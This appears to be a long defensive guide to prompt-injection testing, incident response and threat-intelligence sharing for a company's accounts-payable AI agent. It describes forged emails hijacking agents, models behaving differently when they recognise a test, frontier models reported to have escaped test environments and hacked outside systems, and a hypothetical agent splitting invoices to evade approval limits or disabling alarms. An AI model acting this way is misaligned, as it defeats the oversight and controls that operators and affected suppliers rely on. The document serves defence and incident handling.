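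Newer benchmarks also keep revealing weaknesses that older ones miss. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and attacks modeled on real ones. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells AI security, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but even one reproducible success would show that a model isn't immune.

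### How to read a supplier's claim

A supplier might tell the manufacturer that its agent "stops 99% of prompt injections". That could be true of a well-protected product or a nearly useless one, so the manufacturer should ask four questions.

The supplier should say whether the test attacks were fixed or adaptive, how old they were, and whether the attackers knew about the defense. A 1% success rate for last year's public attacks is much weaker evidence of security than a 1% success rate for people who spent two weeks trying to break this product.

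**How many attempts did the attacker get, and how did the supplier count successes?** In a test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the percentage of attempts that succeeded. A rate of 1.4% means an average of 1.4 successes per environment. The attacker could have succeeded once in most environments or many times in a few. The manufacturer should also ask for the percentage of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded.

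The result of an attack test depends on which tools the agent had. A result for a coding agent is weak evidence about one that reads invoices, and a chatbot with no tools can't make a payment, however badly it performs in a test.

**Which safeguards outside the model were on?** In the same browser test, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 4.8 in coding, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them. A supplier that builds an agent on one of these models may not get the safeguards that the model's developer adds to its own products, in which case the higher figure is the relevant one.

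Suppliers may not be able to answer every question, because developers differ in what they disclose. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one had published attack success rates over many attempts, with safeguards both on and off. The manufacturer can ask to run its own attacks on a trial version, and should be wary of a contract that forbids this.

The six national agencies call reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible" for now, and they warn that agents may behave differently during a test. There is some evidence for this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigators judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and let that affect a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioral tests. Those tests covered the model's general conduct, not prompt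 injection, and cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behavior. Still, a model that recognizes an artificial attack might resist it more firmly than a real one, so test emails should look like the department's real mail.

Yet the agencies also want companies to use evaluations to decide when an agent can have more access, which is hard to justify if the evaluations are so unreliable. A sensible compromise is to expand access based on test results only for actions that the company can undo. After 300 clean attempts, the manufacturer might let the agent correct addresses without review, since the register keeps the old ones, but it still shouldn't let the agent change bank details.

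## Detecting and containing an incident

Tests won't find every weakness, so the manufacturer also needs a plan for when its accounts-payable agent does something harmful. Hengesbaugh (2026), who chairs the data and cyber practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, thinks many organizations have rehearsed responding to ransomware or stolen passwords but few have updated those plans for AI (*Thought for the week*). Official advice is also catching up. The general US guide is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). After a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update to its incident response guidelines as future work.

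### The order of the steps

For an agent, the response has eight steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Stop the agent, including any actions still waiting in a queue.
3. Withdraw its credentials.
4. Preserve the evidence.
5. Find everything the agent touched.
6. Undo what can be undone.
7. Tell the people and companies affected.
8. Decide whether and when to restart.

The company should stop the agent without waiting to find the cause, because the investigation may take days. Shutting down the agent's computer or reinstalling the software may erase the context that led to the harmful action, which investigators may need. Suspending the computer stops the agent and preserves what is in memory.

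Stopping the model may not stop everything it started. The agent may have set up scheduled jobs, passed work to another agent or left false payments for the clerk to release that afternoon. The clerk therefore needs to hear about the incident within minutes, even if nobody yet knows which payments are false.

### What to log

A hijacked agent still has a valid identity and the right permissions, so its changes look ordinary in the supplier register's log. Changes made by a thief using the agent's token look ordinary too. A stolen credential lets attackers act under a false identity and evade detection, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

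Alarms therefore have to cover unusual behavior as well as failed logins. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) recommends watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the system. This would catch an agent that changes 30 addresses a minute but could easily miss one that prepares a single false payment. To catch slower attacks, the manufacturer could add a fictitious supplier to the register and raise an alarm whenever anyone opens the record, since no real task requires it. It could also check each night that every address change matches a clerk's request.

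Once an alarm goes off, the company has to work out whether someone hijacked the agent, someone stole its token, or the agent acted unprompted. For each call, it should have a record of:

- the request that started the task, and who made it
- everything the model received before it proposed the call, including tool results and saved memories, with the source of each
- the call that the model proposed, the call that the software sent, and any approval
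- the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools
- the network address the call came from, and which token it used
- a call number that appears in both the agent's log and the service's log

The log should identify the token by a reference number, because a thief could use a token copied into the log. The records will also contain suppliers' bank details and employees' email, so the company should restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

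| Evidence | Hijacked agent | Stolen token | Agent acting unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity in the service's log | The agent's | The agent's | The agent's |
| Matching call in the agent's own log | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| Network address | The usual one | Often unfamiliar | The usual one |
| What the model read beforehand | Material that calls for the action | Nothing relevant | A task, but nothing that calls for the action |

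Comparing call counts makes token theft easier to spot. If the register logged 412 calls under the agent's identity today but the agent's software logged only 400, the other 12 probably came from someone else using its token. Matching counts make theft less likely but don't rule it out, because an intruder who controls the agent's computer can send calls through the agent's software.

Showing that an agent acted unprompted is hardest, because investigators have to rule out every source of hostile instructions. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, or the agent may have saved a false note weeks earlier. Investigators can ask the model why it acted, but its answer may be wrong and needs checking. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) says that existing incident response frameworks don't adequately deal with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. An organization that can't tell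 how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to. With good logs, the manufacturer can suspend one agent and keep the rest of the department running.

### Stopping after two minutes

Suppose the manufacturer had given its agent a single 60-minute token that could change every supplier's address, instead of the narrow tokens described earlier. Just after receiving it, the agent reads a forged email and starts making 30 changes a minute. If nobody intervenes, it makes 30 × 60 = 1,800 changes before the token expires. If the company stops it after two minutes, it makes 30 × 2 = 60. At two minutes per record, a clerk would need two hours to check and restore 60 addresses, but 60 hours for 1,800.

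Even the larger figure assumes that the agent can't get another token. If it can renew its token throughout an eight-hour night, it can make 14,400 changes.

The right way to stop the calls depends on who is making them. This table compares the hijacked agent with a thief who copies the token at the same moment and works at the same speed:

| What the company does after two minutes | Calls by the hijacked agent | Calls by the thief |
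|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Stops the agent | 60 | 1,800 |
| Cancels the token, but the register doesn't check for cancellations | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Tells the register to refuse all calls under the agent's identity | 60 | 60 |

The situation in the third row can occur because a service that verifies signed tokens by itself accepts them until they expire, even if they have been canceled. A canceled token can also keep working if the service relies on the saved result of an earlier check or checks only when a session begins.

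At 2:02 p.m. nobody knows whether this is a hijack or a theft, so the company should both stop the agent and block its identity at every service it uses. If a service can't block one identity, the company may be able to replace the key that signs its tokens. Replacing the key is a last resort because once services stop trusting the old one, every token signed with it fails, including those of employees and other agents. The company should rehearse each method and time how long the calls continue.

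### From evidence to restart

After stopping the agent, the company can copy the agent's saved memories, its tools and the contents of the suspended computer. CISA advises teams to practice collecting disk images, files and memory captures before they need them. The company should also ask the model's provider for its records the same day, in case the provider deletes them after a set time.

Investigators should search for affected records starting from the first suspicious event, which may be well before the alarm. If the forged email arrived on Monday and the alarm went off on Tuesday, they need to check Monday's payments too. They should list what the agent read as well as what it changed, because it may have exposed confidential prices or a password. They should also check any other agent that read the same email or relied on this agent's notes.

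If a payment has already gone out, the company should call the bank before it restores any addresses, because the chance of recovering the money may shrink by the hour. It should also change every password that entered the agent's context. It can't take back prices that have reached a competitor, but it can tell the suppliers concerned. They will need to know what was exposed, when, and what to do, such as ignoring messages about a new bank account.

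Pressure to restart the agent will build quickly in a department that receives 60 invoices a day. Before restarting it, the company should find the cause of the incident, fix it and repeat the attack on a test copy. If it can't find the cause, it could restart the agent with permission to read orders but not to change records or prepare payments. Someone other than the manager with the backlog should decide whether to restart.

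### Attackers who run their own agents

Some attackers now break into organizations using tools that CISA calls agentic offensive frameworks. These tools, such as ARTEX and Cairn, use language-model agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. In its November 30 alert, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected.

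Like any other intruder, these attackers can get in through an unpatched server and steal the agent's token, without having to fool the manufacturer's agent. The frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organizations and along more routes at once, but CISA says they don't change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. GAO describes a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services in a widespread campaign, but reportedly got in with old stolen credentials, on devices with weak passwords and no second login check.

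Familiar defenses still matter, including installing security updates promptly, strong login checks, least privilege and separate network segments. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) says the agency validated its recommended measures against attack plans and vulnerabilities that AI had produced or found. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than stopping a live attacker who can change the plan.

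Defenders do have less time to respond. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said some attackers using ARTEX went from targeting an organization to gaining privileged access in under three hours (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). Once attackers have a foothold, they can steal data within minutes (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*). In the same article, Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour." In the address example, an hour's delay would allow all 1,800 calls.

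The FBI's 90-day Countershift campaign, which began the same day as CISA's alert, recommends six actions. The first is to decide in advance who can act in an emergency, which protections can start automatically, and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service. The second is to know what each password or key used by software can reach and how to disable it. Constantin also describes a third, which is to check software updates before installing them and be ready to remove a harmful one quickly.

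The manufacturer can let software pause the agent without human approval. If a false alarm stops the agent for half an hour of an eight-hour day, about four invoices will be late. Shutting down the whole payment system could delay wages, so a named manager should make that decision, with a deputy for nights and holidays. This division also fits one of GAO's policy options, which is to require human authorization when an AI security tool proposes a consequential action.

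Automatic pauses will work only if the alarms detect the attack. Zorz reports that these frameworks currently gain speed at the expense of stealth, so alarms for sudden bursts of activity have a reasonable chance of catching them. That advantage could disappear if attackers slow their agents down. Roth recommends reducing what attackers can reach to the few functions people need for their work. Agents can examine old interfaces and forgotten websites with little effort, including ones a skilled human attacker might have ignored, so being small or obscure no longer offers much protection.

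Smaller organizations may struggle to follow this advice. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes several security executives who welcomed the guidance but doubted it would be enough on its own. One described a worker at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to figure out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. Two of the executives want the government to fund shared round-the-clock monitoring. Their companies could benefit from more security spending, but a utility with nobody on duty at night still needs either outside help or a safe automatic response.

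### The October 2026 key practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices in October 2026, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the practices focus on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

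The federal recommendations followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The wide range suggests that monitoring was too poor for anyone to know how many there were.

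The agencies use the term "super intelligence (SI) agents," following the change in federal terminology. Their definition covers AI systems that act on their own toward a goal, and doesn't require superhuman ability. NIST's center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) still used the old name, CAISI, in May.

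The practices fall into five stages. The last column shows how the manufacturer might apply them:

| Stage | Key practices | At the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organizational and staff readiness | Rehearse stopping the agent |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | Set off the alarm on purpose to check that it works |
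| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Suspend the agent's computer and copy its memory |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the failure on a test copy |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Phone the suppliers whose records changed |

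Much of the preparation is ordinary security work, such as least privilege and restricted network access, but some of it reflects what capable agents can do. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organizations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They recommend single-use infrastructure, limits on communication between agents, and particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. They also recommend a written policy for responding to defined scenarios, with automated enforcement.

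The fourth practice addresses a weakness in how developers monitor their agents. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in tests because there is so much data to review. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks.

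### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

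Under this definition, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because the attacker gave the instruction. The agencies also count the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed. A prompt injection is therefore not a control incident by itself, even if it causes a serious loss.

At the manufacturer, the definitions would apply roughly like this:

- A forged email leads the agent to prepare a false payment. This is a security incident, but not a control incident.
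- The agent splits an invoice to avoid the approval limit, though nobody told it to. This is a control incident if the action is significant.
- The agent tries to split an invoice, and the payment system rejects it. This would probably be a near-miss.
- While following the forged email, the agent also disables an alarm, which the email never mentioned. This could be a control incident within a security incident.

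The agencies distinguish a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is an information system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. A control incident can also happen outside computer security. The agencies give unauthorized financial transactions as one example.

The repair depends on the type of incident. After an injection, the manufacturer has to find and remove the hostile text and identify any other agent that read it. A control incident involves no hostile text, so the manufacturer has to change the task, the model or the permissions.

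The NSA's announcement of the practices defines control incidents less clearly. It describes them as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent," which seems to include an injection (NSA, 2026). A company that counts its control incidents should say which definition it used, or its numbers could mislead anyone who compares them with another company's.

### Do the practices help outside victims?

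The practices leave victims "dangerously exposed," according to the summary of Parnes's (2026) opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells breach detection and response services and could gain from more attention to victims' needs. The objection still deserves an answer because several of the summer's incidents harmed organizations that had no part in the tests.

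The agencies do address these organizations. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, practice 9 is to notify the government, and practice 10 is to share information publicly, which could help victims the developer hasn't identified. Under practice 2, developers should also set up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents.

But all of these steps depend on the organization that ran the agent, which can't notify anyone of an escape it hasn't noticed. The practices are also voluntary, so they give victims no right to be told even when the organization does notice. A victim may see only an intrusion from an unfamiliar address, while the developer holds the records of what the agent read and did. Parnes is therefore right about whom the practices mainly serve, although the phrase "dangerously exposed" doesn't account for the three reporting practices.

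A victim can follow the ordinary steps for responding to an intrusion without knowing whether a person or an agent was responsible. It can block the access, save its logs and change any exposed credentials. If the traces point to a particular developer, the victim can ask that developer to preserve its records.

The manufacturer's own agent could also cause such an incident by harming a supplier. The supplier may notice first, for example when a payment notice goes to the wrong address. The agent would read any complaint sent to the shared mailbox, and it might be the cause of the problem. Suppliers therefore need a phone number or a separate mailbox that reaches a person who can stop the agent.

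## What firms can usefully share after an attack

Once the manufacturer has contained an incident, other companies with similar agents could use what it has learned. It may also have to tell an authority. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
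|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from each other and preventing harm | Showing an authority what is going wrong | Containing the harm and repairing it |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all the participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Varies |
| Parties | Companies, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and whoever the incident affects |

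The Forum wrote this for developers of the most advanced models, but it also applies to the manufacturer. Suspending the agent and phoning suppliers counts as response, filing a legally required notice counts as reporting, and telling another manufacturer how a forged email got through counts as sharing.

Confusing the three can make each less effective. The Forum expects companies to share less if joining a sharing group could expose them to a legal duty to report. A deadline that requires companies to report the cause of an attack before they know it will produce unreliable reports. An authority can also receive plenty of reports without having the staff to act on them.

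The Forum also thinks near-misses usually belong in voluntary channels, because a broad duty to report would make the serious cases hard to find. Its members are AI developers, which would have to file many of those reports, so it has an interest in keeping the duty narrow. But volume is a real problem, since the manufacturer's payment system might reject dozens of invoices a week, nearly all because of typing errors.

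Documents also use the terms differently. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA use a single "report" stage for contacting affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Under the Forum's definitions, only notifying the government is incident reporting.

### From indicators to weaknesses

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their traces that helps others prevent or detect attacks. It has layers, and firms could share information at each one about postmark-mcp, the email tool that secretly copied its users' mail to its developer.

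The most specific information firms can share is indicators of compromise, which are traces that suggest an intrusion. For postmark-mcp, these include version 1.0.16 of the package and the address that received the copies. A company can search its records for both in minutes. But attackers can easily change indicators, and a new package name and address would defeat the search.

Firms can also share the attacker's method. The developer published 15 harmless versions of the tool to win users, then added the code for the theft in an update. Another criminal could do the same with a calendar tool, and a company that knew about the method might review updates more carefully.

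The last layer is the weakness that let the method work. Companies installed updates without reviewing them, and the tool handled every outgoing email. Fixing this weakness protects a company from attackers it has never heard of, but takes more work than searching a log.

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco drew a similar ranking, the "pyramid of pain", which orders kinds of evidence by how much trouble it causes attackers when defenders can detect them. File fingerprints are at the bottom, because attackers can replace them with almost no effort, and attackers' methods are at the top.

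### STIX and the Traffic Light Protocol

A company that receives hundreds of indicators a day can't copy them into its security software by hand. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard from the consortium OASIS, gives them a form that software can read. A STIX file contains a set of objects, each with a type, and relationships that link them. A file about postmark-mcp might contain:

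1. An indicator, with a search pattern for any email blind-copied to the developer's address, and dates between which the pattern is worth using.
2. An attack pattern, which describes the method of adding malicious code in an update.
3. A course of action, such as removing the tool and replacing any passwords sent through it.
4. Two relationships, recording that the indicator is a sign of the attack pattern and that the course of action reduces the harm from it.

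The recipient's software can automatically search its mail logs for the indicator, but the description of the method is mostly prose, so a person has to read it and decide what it means for their own systems.

STIX predates the spread of agents and fits them imperfectly. Its "tool" object means legitimate software that attackers use, so a report would list the manufacturer's mail connector as "software". It has no standard object for an agent's permissions or the text in its context. A company can put these in a description or define an extension, but other companies' software may not be able to process the extension.

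The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) tells recipients how far they may pass something on. The current version, from FIRST, an association of incident response teams, has four colors and one stricter variant:

- **TLP:RED** is only for the individual people who receive it.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** may circulate within the recipient's organization, to people who need it.
- **TLP:AMBER** may also go to the organization's clients who need it.
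- **TLP:GREEN** may go to the recipient's wider community, but not to the public.
- **TLP:CLEAR** may go to anyone. NIST, NSA and CISA used this marking for their October practices, though copyright rules still apply.

STIX can attach a marking to each object, so one file can contain both a public description of a method and a restricted indicator. The markings work only if recipients honor them, since TLP is a convention with no encryption or access control. They also cover only who may see the information. The voluntary agreement among the Forum's members also limits what recipients may do with it. For example, they may use it to build indicators of compromise, but only for safety and security.

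### Why a copy of the attack goes out of date

The hostile text is one of the least durable things a company could share after an injection, because the attacker can easily reword it. If a forged email has six sentences and the attacker writes five versions of each, they can be combined into 5⁶ = 15,625 different emails, and a filter looking for an exact copy of one will miss the other 15,624. Software that looks for similar wording will catch more of them, but it will also catch more real emails from suppliers, since the forgery imitates those.

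An attack text that worked on one agent may also fail on another, because the model is different or because the text depends on a tool the second agent doesn't have. In the Gray Swan competition, for example, none of the attacks that had beaten one of the weaker models worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that sees a shared sample fail on its own agent could wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. Some patterns do work across agents, such as the family of attacks in the same competition that presented the situation as a simulation. A description of that family would probably help a defender more than any single text from it.

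The records around the text are also hard to share. To show why the agent acted as it did, the manufacturer would need to disclose the model's input, which might include other suppliers' prices, employees' email and perhaps a password.

Publishing the text of an injection can also help other attackers. With an ordinary software flaw, researchers can often wait until the maker has fixed it before publishing the details, as they did with EchoLeak. An injection may never have a complete fix, so publishing a working text may never become safe. The case for publishing is that defenders need real attacks to test against, and that skilled attackers can write their own. Firms can meet most of the defenders' need by sending the text privately to developers who can use it and describing only the mechanism in public, which avoids giving unskilled attackers a ready-made attack.

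Sharing the hostile text can expose the recipient's agents to attack. If a security team uses an agent to summarize incoming threat reports, that agent will also read the injected instructions. The sender should put the text in a separate, clearly labeled file, and the recipient should keep its agents from reading that file.

### Details that stay useful longer

Some facts about an attack stay useful after the attacker has changed the wording:

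| Detail | Example | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Entry route | A PDF attached to an email in a shared mailbox | When agents no longer read such attachments, or treat them as untrusted |
| Permission abused | One token that could edit every supplier's address | When companies issue narrower tokens |
| Tool and version | postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | When nobody runs that version |
| Way to detect the behavior | An address change with no matching request from a clerk | When attackers find a way to forge the request |

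None of these reveals the hostile text, and few require private data. They are also harder for the attacker to change than the text is. Rewording an email takes seconds, but an attacker who loses access to the mailbox has to find another way to reach the agent.

Some detection rules stay useful longer than others. An alarm triggered by more than five address changes in a minute would miss an attacker who slowed the agent to one change a minute. A rule that checks that each change matches a clerk's request would work at any speed.

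An attack on an agent may still leave behind ordinary indicators, such as a fraudster's bank account, cryptocurrency wallet or registered web domain. These are worth sharing quickly because they are harder to replace than a paragraph of text.

### CISA's collaboration playbook

The main US government document on sharing information about attacks on AI systems is the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. CISA published it in January 2025 through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which brings together government agencies and companies. CISA developed it with federal, international and private-sector partners, drawing partly on two 2024 exercises that simulated AI security incidents. The playbook is for AI providers, developers and adopters, so it covers both the manufacturer and the company that built its model.

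Sharing under the playbook is voluntary. It encourages companies to pass on suspicious activity and trends before anything goes wrong, and it has a checklist for incidents and vulnerabilities. The checklist asks, among other things, for:

- what happened, and how and when the company noticed
- which AI systems were involved
- technical evidence, such as indicators of compromise and the attacker's methods
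- who suffered harm, and how badly
- what the company has done about it

JCDC partners send this information directly to the collaborative, and other organizations can use CISA's general reporting channels. CISA checks it, compares it with what it already knows and decides who else needs it. It may warn other likely victims, work with a vendor on a fix, or publish an advisory that leaves out the source's name. Companies can put a TLP marking on what they send.

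The checklist covers all AI systems, so a company reporting an attack on an agent should add which credential the agent used, what that credential allowed and which tool made the call, even where the checklist has no question about them. Without these details, CISA might learn that a chatbot received a malicious email but not that a single token could rewrite 4,000 supplier records.

CISA doesn't appear to have replaced the playbook. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including CISA, recommended it in their May 2026 guidance, and no successor had appeared by early December. The "archived content" notice now on CISA's press release for the launch applies to the press release, not the playbook.

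The bodies around the playbook have changed. In July 2026, the White House said it would formally bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). By November, it was also promoting an AI task force that didn't include CISA, and experts warned that the group might struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). The 2015 law behind the playbook's legal protections is also close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A company can still follow the playbook, but it should check the current contact details and legal position before an incident, while it has time to ask a lawyer.

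### Is threat intelligence missing attacks on agents?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that threat intelligence for agents is still developing and has significant gaps. They say that catalogs such as MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications focus on weaknesses in language models, and that industry reports emphasize misuse of AI platforms over threats unique to agents.

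The first complaint is only partly fair, since OWASP also has a top ten list of risks for agents. But even a complete catalog of risks can't replace threat intelligence, because the manufacturer can learn from a threat report which tool and version turned malicious last week, rather than only that tools may turn malicious.

The second complaint is better supported. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations. The report was detailed and useful, but it covered an attacker's own use of an agent, not an attack on someone else's. CISA's alert of November 30, 2026 also covers attackers' tools. It names five frameworks, including PentAGI and HexStrike, and recommends ordinary network defenses. EconoTimes reported that the White House task force met on November 12 and discussed how to encourage banks, energy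 companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. That term might not cover an email that hijacks a bank's own agent.

One exception is Microsoft's 2026 report on companies that try to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, which covers attacks on agents and gives security teams something to search for. Several developers also disclosed in summer 2026 that their own models had escaped from tests and broken into outside systems, as Johnson reported. Those incidents were neither customer misuse nor attacks on agents. Much of the best public evidence on malicious tools, though, has come from security companies such as Koi and Unit 42.

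The gap may exist partly because the evidence is split between the model's developer and the firm that was attacked. The developer can see suspicious requests passing through its service and close an attacker's account, but only the manufacturer knows that no clerk asked for an address change. Neither can recognize the whole attack alone, which supports the agencies' advice to work with major AI developers and governments to collect threat information. The agencies also recommend tracking attackers and techniques over time, and agreeing on categories across industries so that a bank and a manufacturer describe the same attack the same way. They don't say what a good report about an agent should contain.

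### A report on the accounts-payable agent

Take the incident from the previous section, in which a forged email led the agent to change suppliers' addresses at 30 a minute until the company stopped it after two minutes. The manufacturer could send other companies a report like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Marking | TLP:GREEN |
| Summary | An email from outside led an accounts-payable agent to replace 60 suppliers' addresses in two minutes. The company lost no money. |
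| Entry route | A PDF attached to an email in a shared invoice mailbox. The text posed as a notice about supplier records. |
| Permission abused | One token, valid for 60 minutes, let the agent edit any supplier's address. |
| Software | Names and versions of the model, the mail tool and the supplier register tool. |
| How to detect it | Look for address changes with no matching request from a clerk. Also look for bursts: this agent had never before made more than three changes in an hour. |
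| Indicators | The two rented mailboxes that the attacker gave as new addresses. Stop searching for them after 90 days. |
| Tests | On a copy of the system, the same email worked in 7 of 20 attempts. With a different model, it failed in all 20. |
| Response | The company suspended the agent, blocked its identity at the register and restored the old addresses. It now issues a separate token for each supplier. |
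| Not known | Whether an intruder controlled the sender's mailbox, and whether other companies received the email. |

The number of attempts in the "Tests" row matters because 20 failures in 20 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 14%, so readers who use the second model shouldn't assume that they are safe. The table includes the usual number of address changes because other companies need to know what was normal to set a sensible alarm.

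The manufacturer left out or replaced several things:

| In the company's own records | In the shared report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of the email and PDF | What the text posed as | A working copy could help another attacker |
| Suppliers' names and old addresses | "60 suppliers" | Fraudsters could target them next |
| Orders and prices in the agent's context | Nothing | They played no part in the attack |
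| The clerks' names | "A clerk" | Readers don't need them |
| Names of internal servers and the token's reference number | What the token allowed and for how long | They would help an intruder and nobody else |
| Date, exact times and factory location | Only the duration | Together they might identify the company |

The model's developer and the maker of the mail tool need more than this because they may be able to change their products. The manufacturer can send them the original text in a separate file marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, with invented names in place of the real supplier's. It should then run the edited version on the test copy. If the attack no longer works, the edit has removed something the attack depended on, and the sample could mislead whoever tests it.

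Each of the 60 suppliers gets a separate notice with the details of its own records. These notices are part of the response to the attack, and the firm shouldn't wait for the report before sending them.

The report shouldn't wait for all the tests either. On the first day, the manufacturer could send the entry route, the permission and the detection rule, which are enough for another company to check its own register. The Forum warns against "low-value noise", which is information without context or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. A list of 300 suspicious emails would probably fit that description, but an early report with those three facts doesn't.

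Early reports will sometimes be wrong. If the company later finds that one of the rented mailboxes belongs to a real supplier, it should withdraw that indicator before others block the supplier's mail. STIX lets the creator of an object revoke it, but this helps only recipients whose software checks for updates. The company should also contact anyone who received the report by email.

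## Channels for sharing between firms, and the law behind them

The manufacturer's report about the forged email has to reach other companies that might receive it. Suppose one of them is a furniture maker whose invoice agent uses the same mail tool. The two companies don't know each other, so the warning has to go through someone who can reach both, such as the model's developer, an industry body or the government. The manufacturer's lawyer will also want to know what could happen if the company admits that one email caused 60 supplier records to be rewritten.

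### The agreement between AI developers

The manufacturer can send the original email to the company that developed its model. If that developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, it can share the technique with its competitors under an agreement all members signed in March 2025. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, given to a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

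The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information that members may share:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorized access to it. Members can share who is behind an attempt, the route they took and any indicators.
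- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks.

The hostile text in the forged email could fit the first two categories, but the Forum calls the agreement "narrowly scoped" and aims it at risks to national security and public safety. A technique that hijacks many companies' agents might qualify, but supplier fraud against one manufacturer probably wouldn't.

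The Frontier Model Forum says in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that it has set up rules and secure systems for confidential exchange, with safeguards for intellectual property and compliance with antitrust law. Members have shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test data and advice on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either research or an attack. It says the sharing has helped members make their models safer, but gives no count of reports and no example of an attack that a report stopped.

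Companies that only deploy agents receive nothing directly. The 2025 announcement limits sharing to members, and the Forum plans to start its pilot with outsiders by adding other frontier AI companies. The furniture maker might still benefit without knowing it if its model's developer learns of the technique and trains the next version to resist it. The Forum also publishes general advice on its website. But the furniture maker most needs the part of the warning about checking whether a single token can edit every supplier's address, and it wouldn't get that from a retrained model or the general advice.

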